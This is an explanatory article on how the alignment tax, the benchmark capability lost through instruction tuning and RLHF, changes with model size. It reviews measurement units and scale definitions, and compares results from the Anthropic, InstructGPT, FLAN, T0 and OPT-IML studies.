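# How the alignment tax varies with model scale

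## What the alignment tax measures, and what counts as scale

The alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developer trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. For example, if a model answered 60% of the questions on a reading test correctly before that training and 57% after it, the tax on that test would be three points. A model can also score higher after the training, and this gain is called an alignment bonus. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the phrase first appeared in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

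Some writers use the term more broadly. The wiki entry *alignment tax* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, applies it to any extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, including developers' time and computing power. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, divided these costs into lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. Leike guessed that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller than GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, would have taken about the same effort. If so, the expense of development takes up a smaller share of a larger model's budget. The effect of scale on lost performance is harder to determine, and lost performance is what experimenters usually mean by the tax.

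A tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave this as their motive for reducing the losses they saw in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow requests. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be too high in a competitive market, since customers can switch suppliers easily. The incentive to use unaligned models is strongest for the most powerful systems if the tax grows with scale, and weakest if it shrinks.

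### From base model to assistant

A language model is a network whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these numbers. The network receives text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next token. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

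A model with only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

Post-training is everything the developer then does to turn the base model into the released one. It often starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on requests paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained on about 13,000 prompts.

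Preference training works from judgements of which of two answers is better. In the usual method the developer first trains a preference model (many papers call it a reward model), which gives any answer a score $r$. The contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The scores have to reproduce those choices through a simple rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

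$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

People should choose A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when A's score is 1 higher, and about 88% of the time when it is 2 higher.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the preference model as a judge. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can push the model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

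$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer the model writes, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before RLHF. The last term measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from an exact formula for the best solution to the RLHF problem. Rearranged, the formula gives an answer's score as $\beta \log\,(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry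 rule and train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

The measured tax depends a good deal on whether testing is zero-shot or few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in Brown and colleagues' experiments, without changing the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, so the prompt alone added nearly seven points. A base model's zero-shot score partly measures whether it picks up what the tester wants, which instruction tuning teaches. Zero-shot comparisons are therefore more likely to show a bonus, and few-shot comparisons are fairer to the base model.

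### The tax as a subtraction

For a model of size $N$ and a stated test on which $C$ is the score,

$$T(N) = C_{\text{before}}(N) - C_{\text{after}}(N)$$

A positive $T$ is a tax, and a negative $T$ is a bonus. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity the same way, with the pretrained model as "before" and the model after safety training as "after". The sign has to be recorded because recording only losses would miss any point where $T$ crosses zero.

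The word "before" in the formula is ambiguous. Sun and colleagues' own experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already post-trained. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) treats tuning such models as a different problem. Training a base model can damage abilities it gained in pretraining, whereas further tuning of an aligned model mostly creates conflicts between alignment goals. Developers can also move alignment earlier. The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic documents into the pretraining text, which leaves no unaligned base model for comparison unless someone trains a second model without them. And if post-training includes practice in mathematics or programming, simply comparing the released model with its base counts the resulting gains as effects of alignment and may hide a real loss.

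A worse difficulty is that a developer can always reach a tax of zero by doing no alignment training, so $T(N)$ means little until one knows how much safety the training added. In RLHF, the penalty weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between the tax and safety. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to try to undo InstructGPT's benchmark losses. The preference model's scores dropped significantly, and the losses on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, never fully went away. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in work by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with a larger loss of general capability.

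If a lab applies one recipe to a small model and a large one, and the large one loses less capability, it may have lost less for the same change in behavior, or the training may have changed its behavior less. To tell these apart, the lab would set a target, such as complying with at most 5% of the harmful requests in a given test, train each model until it reaches that target, and then compare its capability before and after training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the capability cost of alignment this way and separates it from the effort needed to reach the target, which is one form of what Canale calls the alignment burden. Canale also found that papers define "safety level" differently, which makes their taxes hard to compare.

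### Points, shares and compute

Even with safety held equal, whether the tax falls with scale can depend on the unit used to measure it. In an invented example, alignment training lowers a small model's score from 40% to 37% and a large model's from 80% to 76%, on a test with four choices per question, where guessing scores 25%. In the same example, ten times the training compute (the total arithmetic spent on training) adds 10 points around the small model's level but only 4 points near the top of the test.

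| Unit of loss (invented figures) | Small model, 40% to 37% | Large model, 80% to 76% | With scale, the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3 | 4 | rises |
| Share of the score above chance | 3 of 15, or 20% | 4 of 55, or about 7% | falls |
| Growth in wrong answers | 60 to 63 per hundred, or 5% | 20 to 24 per hundred, or 20% | rises |
| Equivalent loss of training compute | a factor of about 2 | a factor of 10 | rises |

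For the compute row, if tenfold compute adds $s$ points, then losing $T$ points is equivalent to dividing compute by $10^{T/s}$. That factor is $10^{3/10}$, or about 2, for the small model and $10^{4/4}$, or 10, for the large one. The large model's four-point loss may look small in points, but it is equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses compute as a unit for comparing improvements across tests, because a 5% gain on one benchmark may reflect more capability than a 5% gain on another. It measures the score of a model trained with compute $C$ after an improvement, then estimates the compute $C'$ that an unimproved model would need to reach that score. The ratio $C'/C$ is the compute-equivalent gain. An alignment tax, expressed in the same unit, is a gain below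 one, here a half for the small model and a tenth for the large.

The effect of a training procedure can vary widely between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's training was equivalent to increasing compute more than 3,900-fold for instruction following and more than 130-fold for some other language benchmarks, but gave no benefit on many more. A model's alignment tax is therefore close to meaningless without the name of the test.

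Leike preferred to measure the tax by the extra compute needed when the model is used. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its performance before alignment, the tax is 100%, because every reply takes twice as much compute. This measure translates directly into a customer's bill. However, it requires a way to pick the better answer, and it gives no figure for a loss that extra attempts cannot repair.

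Most experiments report the tax in plain points, which are easy to read but a poor guide across model sizes. A tiny model that scores at chance has no measured ability to lose, so it will show no tax. Compute equivalents magnify noise, especially for large models. In the invented example, a measurement error of one point changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.3 for the small model and 1.8 for the large one. The share above chance is probably the best simple measure of how much ability survives the training, while compute better measures what the developer has given up.

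### Parameters, compute or capability

"Scale" has at least as many meanings. The most common is the number of parameters, but even that depends on which parameters are counted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Based on the dimensions in the paper, including that table would add about 1% to the largest model's count but around 34 million parameters to the smallest model's, more than twice its stated size.

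Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count further. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that one token passes through. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4 has one trillion total and 49 billion active. The active count also depends on whether it includes the input embeddings. For a model with 31.7 billion total parameters, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an active count of 3.31 billion without them and 3.75 billion with them.

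For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, "size" can mean either the active or the total parameter count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ties the computation needed per token to the active count, and both the memory needed and the knowledge stored to the total. An explanation of the tax based on storage capacity would therefore use the total, and one based on computation per token would use the active count. A statement such as "the tax disappears above 10 billion parameters" is ambiguous for these models unless the count is specified.

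Training compute is a second possible measure of scale. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Askell and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a quarter as many active parameters but was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 20 times the compute. Canale calls parameter count alone an ambiguous measure of capability because the most efficient way to use a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and training text together.

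Compute is also an imperfect measure of scale, because it doesn't reflect how well the developer used it. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, that can beat ordinary models trained with six to seven times as much compute. Another option is to compare models by what they can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time, so it can compare two models even if no test was run on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch set the index's units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

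Measured capability is the most meaningful scale axis and the easiest to misuse. A released model's score already includes the effects of post-training, so the axis should use the base model's score. That score should also come from different tests than the one used to measure the tax. Otherwise, a lucky base model result inflates both capability and the tax, which creates a trend out of noise.

The claim at issue is that, for a given training method and an equal level of safety, $T(N)$ falls as $N$ grows and eventually turns negative. It grew out of experiments in which small models lost capability and large ones lost little or gained.

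## The first experiments across model sizes

The idea that large models avoid the alignment tax comes mainly from two studies by the AI developer Anthropic, which tested alignment methods on one family of seven models in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT study, published between them, covered three sizes of GPT-3, and the largest model lost the most performance on several of its tests.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

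Askell and colleagues began with a method that changes no parameters. Two of them wrote fourteen imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words long altogether, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. This text was placed before each question the model had to answer. A base model continues in the same manner as the prompt, so it acts as a rough assistant. With this method, the tax is the score without the prompt minus the score with it. The seven models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

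A long prompt takes up space in the context window (the text a model can process at once) and uses computation on every request. The researchers therefore wanted a model that behaves as if the prompt were there. Ordinary training on the fourteen conversations would have a different effect, which they illustrated with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list doesn't start with 64, although it quickly continues the sequence once the counting has started.

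Their solution was context distillation, which minimizes the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The original model reads $X$ with the prompt in front of it, and the model in training reads $X$ alone. The loss reaches zero when the two give the same probability to every next token. To save storage, Askell and colleagues recorded only the 50 likeliest next tokens at each position and lumped all others into a 51st category. The loss for one token was therefore

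$$\sum_{i=1}^{51} q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the prompted model gives to category $i$ and $p_i$ the probability from the model in training. Half the text came from pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

In the first formula for context distillation, each model is its own teacher, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) still defines the method that way. But in the experiment, Askell and colleagues recorded probabilities only from the prompted 52B model and trained every size on those, so the six smaller models learned from a much larger model as well as from the prompt. Any comparison of the distilled models by size therefore mixes the two effects. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses a newer variant, in which the student generates text without the prompt and is trained toward the teacher's probabilities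 on that text.

The contrast between small and large models was sharpest on coding tests. HumanEval gives a model the first lines of a Python function and a description of its purpose, and the tester runs the code the model writes. The researchers adapted a second test, QuixBugs, to the same format and ran both on versions of the seven models with extra training on Python. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. The researchers wrote that the prompt presumably confused the small models, which is plausible because a tiny model had to pick out a request for code after thousands of words of unrelated chat.

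But the prompted condition also framed the request for code as a conversation, in which the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it is correct. Correct code is more likely to follow that statement than to follow a bare function header. Some of the bonus at 13B and 52B may come from this line, provided that only the larger models could use the hint.

Lambada gave a different result. It asks for the last word of a passage, which requires understanding the whole passage. Both the prompt and context distillation imposed a small tax that did not depend significantly on model size. The result is hard to interpret because Lambada scores are so sensitive to layout. The official version has typos and odd spacing, and switching to a cleaned-up version changed the scores far more than the prompt did. People often cite the study as evidence that the tax vanishes with scale, but Canale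 lists the Lambada result as evidence against that trend.

The prompt also improved alignment more in larger models. Its benefit grew with model size on about 200 comparisons that the researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When the models were given toxic text to continue, the prompt reduced the toxicity of the output more in larger models, and the bigger reductions appeared at around 13 billion parameters. Small models therefore lost more performance on the coding tests and gained less alignment from the prompt. Comparing models at equal safety would have made the advantage of scale look larger.

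Prompting is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still carry a cost.

### RLHF on the same seven sizes

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a stronger method on models of the same sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations they picked the more helpful reply, and in another they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one. Most of the study's results are based on about 140,000 of these comparisons.

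RLHF started from the context-distilled models, with no supervised training on answers written by people. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was tiny ($\beta = 0.001$), and the researchers suspected that they could have dropped it. They then compared the trained models with the original base models on seven tests:

- MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which are multiple-choice exams
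- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text
- Lambada
- TriviaQA, which asks for facts

Averaged over the seven tests, zero-shot accuracy fell in the small models and rose at 13B and 52B. Bai and colleagues called the small models' taxes "severe" and the large models' gains modest. When the aligned and unaligned versions of a large model both saw worked examples first, they scored about the same, so examples in the prompt could supply the gain equally well. The researchers had hoped for more, arguing that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction alone as an unaligned model does with examples. They said their models were "very far" from doing so. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, RLHF closed a bit less than half of that gap.

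TriviaQA was the only zero-shot test on which even the 13B and 52B models did not improve. It gives no answer choices, so the model has to produce the fact itself. RLHF may have weakened the models' recall of facts, but accuracy scores can't separate that from a possible change in how the models phrase their answers. The researchers noted that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, which can hurt on rigidly formatted tests.

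The tax also appeared in text prediction, the task the models were originally trained on. Compared with base models that had extra training on Python, the RLHF models were worse at predicting the text of answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, but better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. RLHF makes models somewhat worse at predicting text even where it improves their benchmark scores.

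The coding experiment tested whether training on ordinary conversation would damage a specialized skill. Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python and trained them with RLHF on feedback data that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, the small models got worse and the larger ones got better. The researchers also gave each version of the 52B model up to 100 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The RLHF model stayed ahead throughout, even after they had tuned the sampling settings separately for each version, although a model with a narrower range of outputs might be expected to do relatively worse as the number of attempts grows.

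However, giving the original Python model a prompt like the one Askell and colleagues had used, with a couple of coding examples added, made it slightly better than the RLHF model. RLHF also brought no benefit when the prompt contained buggy code. The bonus seems to come more from easier access to skills the model already had than from new programming ability.

### Why the small models may have done so badly

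Almost all the feedback data came from conversations with 52B models, which Bai and colleagues suggested might explain the pattern. A preference model trained on a 52B model's writing may score a 13-million-parameter model's much clumsier text inaccurately. The researchers saw instability in the smaller models during training and attributed it to this mismatch. If they were right, part of the small models' tax came from the choice of data, and a lab that collected feedback on its own small model's answers might see a smaller tax.

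In four of the seven tests, the prompt listed the multiple-choice answers with letters. This layout raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones, so some curves jumped suddenly with size. Bai and colleagues called these jumps arguably misleading. The layout may have hidden some of the small models' tax by pushing their scores toward chance. It may also have inflated the bonus at 13B and 52B, if RLHF mostly taught those models to handle lettered options.

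Bai and colleagues wrote that models below about 10 billion parameters show an alignment tax, but they tested nothing between 2.7 billion and 13 billion, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. For coding, the range is wider, from 810 million to 13 billion, because they couldn't get stable training on the 2.7B Python model and left it out.

Bai and colleagues concluded that people who study alignment only in small models could reach wrong conclusions about large ones. A researcher with access only to models under 3 billion parameters would have reported that RLHF damages capability, which was true of those models. The overall pattern didn't surprise Bai and colleagues, since they saw aligned behavior as one more skill that larger models learn more easily. Their larger preference models also handled mixed helpful and harmless data better.

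### InstructGPT's losses by size

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and readers can calculate the tax at each size from the paper's full table of scores.

They also tested a remedy. During RLHF, they kept training the model on samples of its original pretraining text, by adding a term to the quantity that RLHF maximizes:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

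This term rewards the model $\pi$ for still predicting pretraining text well, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. A single value of $\gamma$, 27.8, worked well at all three sizes. The models released as InstructGPT were trained with this term.

The table below gives the tax in points relative to GPT-3, with bonuses as negative numbers. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests, and SST involves classifying snippets of text as positive or negative.

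| Test | RLHF alone, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| DROP, few-shot | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
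| French to English, few-shot | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| SST, zero-shot | −22.5 | −20.4 | −2.2 | −22.0 | −28.5 | −0.2 |
| SST, few-shot | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With RLHF alone, the 175B model had the highest tax on both reading tests and on translation, with or without examples in the prompt. This is the opposite of what would happen if the tax disappeared above 10 billion parameters. But on RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the same model gained 14 points without examples and 10 with them.

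On zero-shot SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 52.0, 58.7 and 64.3 at the three sizes. After RLHF, the scores were 45.4, 47.4 and 43.7. They no longer rose with model size, and the tax grew with scale only because the larger models had started with higher scores. Scores on DROP flattened in the same way.

The scoring may be part of the cause. Both tests use an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that match the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced). If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model gives a correct nine-word sentence containing those three words, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 33%, so its F1 score is 50%. A model that habitually answered in full sentences would therefore have a limited score at every size. But worked examples should have shown the model that short answers were wanted, and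 at 175B the few-shot tax on SQuADv2 was still 17.8 points. Either the trained model did not follow the style of the examples or it had become worse at reading.

The SST results show that a zero-shot bonus can be misleading. Without examples, the 1.3B base model scored 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and RLHF raised this by more than 22 points. With examples, the same base model scored 84% and the RLHF model scored lower. The small base model could already judge sentiment, but this ability didn't show in the zero-shot test. The bonus almost disappeared at 175B because the base model of that size scored 90% without examples.

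The direction of the trend also depended on the stage of training. For models that had only the supervised stage, the zero-shot tax on SQuADv2 fell as size increased, from 15.1 to 12.1 to 6.6 points. For models that also had RLHF, it rose with size. However, the RLHF models weren't trained directly from these supervised models. Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from other supervised models, which had a shorter training run and some pretraining text mixed in.

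### What the pretraining text preserved

Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the few-shot losses and turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain. Scores on translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's at every size. Contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as before. Adding the pretraining text roughly doubled RLHF training time, but training the 175B model this way still took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

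The amount of training also mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them, even with the pretraining text.

The remedy had a cost that did depend on size. On TruthfulQA, in the version with sample questions and answers in the prompt, the share of true answers changed as follows:

| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
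|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| RLHF alone | 55% | 59% | 76% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 30% | 48% | 71% |

At 1.3B, the pretraining text erased the gain in truthfulness. The 6B model kept about 70% of the gain, and the 175B model about 90%. Under two other prompts the larger models kept less, between a third and four fifths, and the smallest again kept almost nothing. This is probably the best evidence in the InstructGPT study that scale helps, because the largest model kept much of both its old skills and its new truthfulness, while the smallest could have only one or the other. Benchmark losses alone don't show this, because the 1.3B model's few-shot tax with pretraining text looks negligible on most tests.

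### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tests. In most of the tests that Bai and colleagues averaged, the model chooses among given answers, while the largest InstructGPT losses came from tests that compare the wording of a free-form answer with a reference. TriviaQA, the test on which Anthropic's large models failed to gain, also requires a free-form answer.

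Prompting accounts for more of it. The bonuses at 13B and 52B were zero-shot, and adding examples to the prompt brought the models level with their base models. The 175B InstructGPT model trained with pretraining text, when also given examples, scored within about three points of GPT-3, above or below, on all five tests in the first table. Both studies suggest that, with examples in the prompt, a large model loses little performance from RLHF, but neither shows a reliable bonus.

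The two groups' results still conflict on HellaSwag, which both used. Anthropic's 13B and 52B models improved on it without any pretraining text in the RLHF stage, while the 175B GPT-3 got worse with RLHF alone and improved only with the pretraining text. The difference must lie in the models, the prompts or the training recipes, which differed considerably. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised training on human answers. Anthropic instead used context distillation, which is much closer to prompting. Ouyang and colleagues also used a 6B preference model at every model size, because they had found that training a 175B one could be unstable.

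That last choice might explain why their biggest model had the largest benchmark losses. The 175B model was trained against a preference model about a thirtieth of its size. Bai and colleagues found that models trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly when a 52B preference model evaluated them. That experiment measured preference scores, so the link to benchmark losses is a guess, but it would fit the InstructGPT figures. The problem would also resemble the one with Anthropic's small models, which were trained against a preference model that had itself been trained on a much larger model's writing. In both studies, the models furthest in size from the source of their feedback had the largest losses.

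The small-model results need the same caution, because a small model doesn't have to lose much benchmark performance if the developer works to protect it. Bai and colleagues reported severe taxes below 10 billion parameters, but the 1.3B InstructGPT model trained with pretraining text lost at most 3.7 points on any of the five few-shot tests. However, adding the pretraining text also eliminated the model's gain in truthfulness.

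The two Anthropic studies also provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would, since both used models of the same design and the same seven sizes. InstructGPT had only three sizes, with none between 6 and 175 billion parameters. Canale notes that most comparisons of alignment across scale cover only two to five sizes within one family, too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of one laboratory's practices.

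## Is there a size below which instruction tuning hurts?

A size threshold for instruction tuning would be a parameter count below which tuning lowers a model's scores and above which it raises them. The best-known candidate comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, 2021). Across the five model sizes tested, tuning lowered scores at 8 billion parameters and below and raised them at 68 billion and above. Bai and colleagues put the equivalent point for RLHF near 10 billion parameters.

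The threshold is the model size at which the alignment tax changes from positive to negative. It is useful as a fact about model size only if it is similar for every reasonable recipe, meaning the base model, tuning data and training settings. If a model well below the threshold gained from instruction tuning under another recipe, that would count against the threshold, provided that the tests were comparable.

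### FLAN and its held-out tasks

Wei and colleagues gathered 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into instructions. Their main base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters, and they called the tuned version FLAN.

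Tuning a model on translation should make it better at translation, so the researchers tested it on tasks it had not been tuned on. They counted a dataset as held out only if the tuning had included nothing from its cluster. To test natural language inference, for example, they removed every dataset of that kind and also the paraphrase datasets, which were too similar. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested.

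To test the effect of size, the researchers tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the same set of about 40 tasks from seven clusters. They held out three other clusters: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory). After tuning, performance on the held-out tasks fell for the three smaller models and rose substantially for the two larger ones. The researchers suggested that learning the tuning tasks might use up a small model's capacity.

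The table below gives some of the 137B model's scores from the main experiment, which held out one cluster at a time. As before, a negative tax is a bonus.

| Test | Zero-shot, base | FLAN | Tax | Few-shot, base | FLAN | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (inference) | 39.6 | 47.7 | −8.1 | 39.0 | 44.2 | −5.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 78.3 | −5.0 | 70.8 | 79.9 | −9.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exam) | 42.0 | 61.7 | −19.7 | 49.4 | 63.7 | −14.3 |
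| TriviaQA (facts) | 18.4 | 55.0 | −36.6 | 55.1 | 57.2 | −2.1 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 79.5 | 92.2 | −12.7 | 83.7 | 93.3 | −9.6 |

Most of the TriviaQA bonus disappears when both models get worked examples, which suggests that the base model had the facts but couldn't infer the task from the zero-shot prompt. On the other four tests, at least five points of the bonus remain. This is a better result for the large model than in Anthropic's RLHF experiments, where worked examples let the base model match the tuned one. But on tests that only require completing a sentence, tuning had no effect or slightly lowered scores. The HellaSwag score, for example, fell from 57.0 to 56.4.

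The size experiment locates the threshold only loosely, because it tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters. It also used a single choice of held-out clusters, and Wei and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have averaged over several. They describe one learning rate and one length of training for all their models, although settings that suit a model with 137 billion parameters may not suit one with 422 million.

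### T0 gains at 3 and 11 billion parameters

A month after FLAN, a large open collaboration reported the opposite result for small models. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned T5, an older Google model, to produce T0, whose main version had 11 billion parameters. They held out four kinds of task at once.

Average accuracy on the 11 held-out datasets rose from 43.0% to 60.8%. T0 matched or beat the 175B GPT-3 on nine of them. A 3B version averaged 51.0%, eight points above the untuned 11B model. Sanh and colleagues noted the conflict with FLAN's result at 8B and called it surprising.

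However, guessing would average 41.7% on these 11 datasets, so the untuned 11B model had almost no ability on them that tuning could damage. The 3B model's advantage came from five datasets, and on the other six it scored within three points of guessing. T0 therefore shows that a small model can gain a lot from instruction tuning, but it can't show whether tuning damages abilities it already has.

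The untuned model did so badly partly because of its prompts. Sanh and colleagues tested both models with the same varied, conversational prompts, which volunteers had written. When they gave GPT-3 ten of these prompts for RTE, one produced 59% accuracy and the other nine had a median of 53%, near the 50% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues tested their base models with GPT-3's prompts, which resemble ordinary text, because LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most writing tasks when given instructions. The FLAN study therefore started from a stronger baseline, so instruction tuning had more room to lower the scores.

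The choice of prompts can also make a tuned model look less capable than it is. T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.7% when the prompts contained instructions and 57.9% when they didn't. Some of FLAN's losses at 8B and below may reflect difficulty with the instruction templates rather than lost ability. Testing the small tuned models with the base model's prompts would have distinguished between these explanations.

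### OPT-IML and the choice of prompt

In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned Meta's OPT models, which have the same decoder-only design as GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT. The researchers assembled about 2,000 tasks from eight collections. On 15 of FLAN's tests, the average zero-shot score rose from 39.2 to 60.9 at 30B and from 40.6 to 65.7 at 175B. They saw no sign of a benefit that emerges only at large scale.

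Those two sizes can't settle the question. A gain at 30B is consistent with FLAN's results, because FLAN has no results between 8B and 68B. It would narrow the range for a common threshold to between 8B and 30B parameters.

The study is more useful for showing how much the tax depends on the prompt. On StoryCloze, with a prompt taken from the GPT-3 work, the 30B model scored 80.3% before tuning and 80.1% after, a tax of 0.2 points. Averaged over the volunteers' varied prompts, the model's score rose from 55.5% to 90.7%, a bonus of 35.2 points. Much of the gain here is tolerance of different wordings, which is valuable to users but is not a better understanding of stories.

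With the GPT-3-style prompts and up to 32 worked examples, instruction tuning raised the average over 14 tests by 3.9 points at 30B and by 0.4 at 175B. But the result at 30B depends on CB, an inference test with only 56 questions in its validation set. The untuned 30B model scored 5.7% on CB, far below the 33% expected from guessing, and the tuned one scored 78.6%. Without CB, tuning lowers the average by 1.3 points at 30B and raises it by 1.7 at 175B. These differences over 13 tests are small, but they are in the direction the scale hypothesis predicts, under the conditions fairest to the base model.

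Iyer and colleagues also tuned one model in FLAN's lower range, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max, on all 1,991 of their tasks. Its score on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, rose from 23.5% to 34.9% without examples in the prompt and from 25.9% to 29.5% with five. It gained 6.8 points on RAFT, a set of practical text-classification tasks, but lost 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

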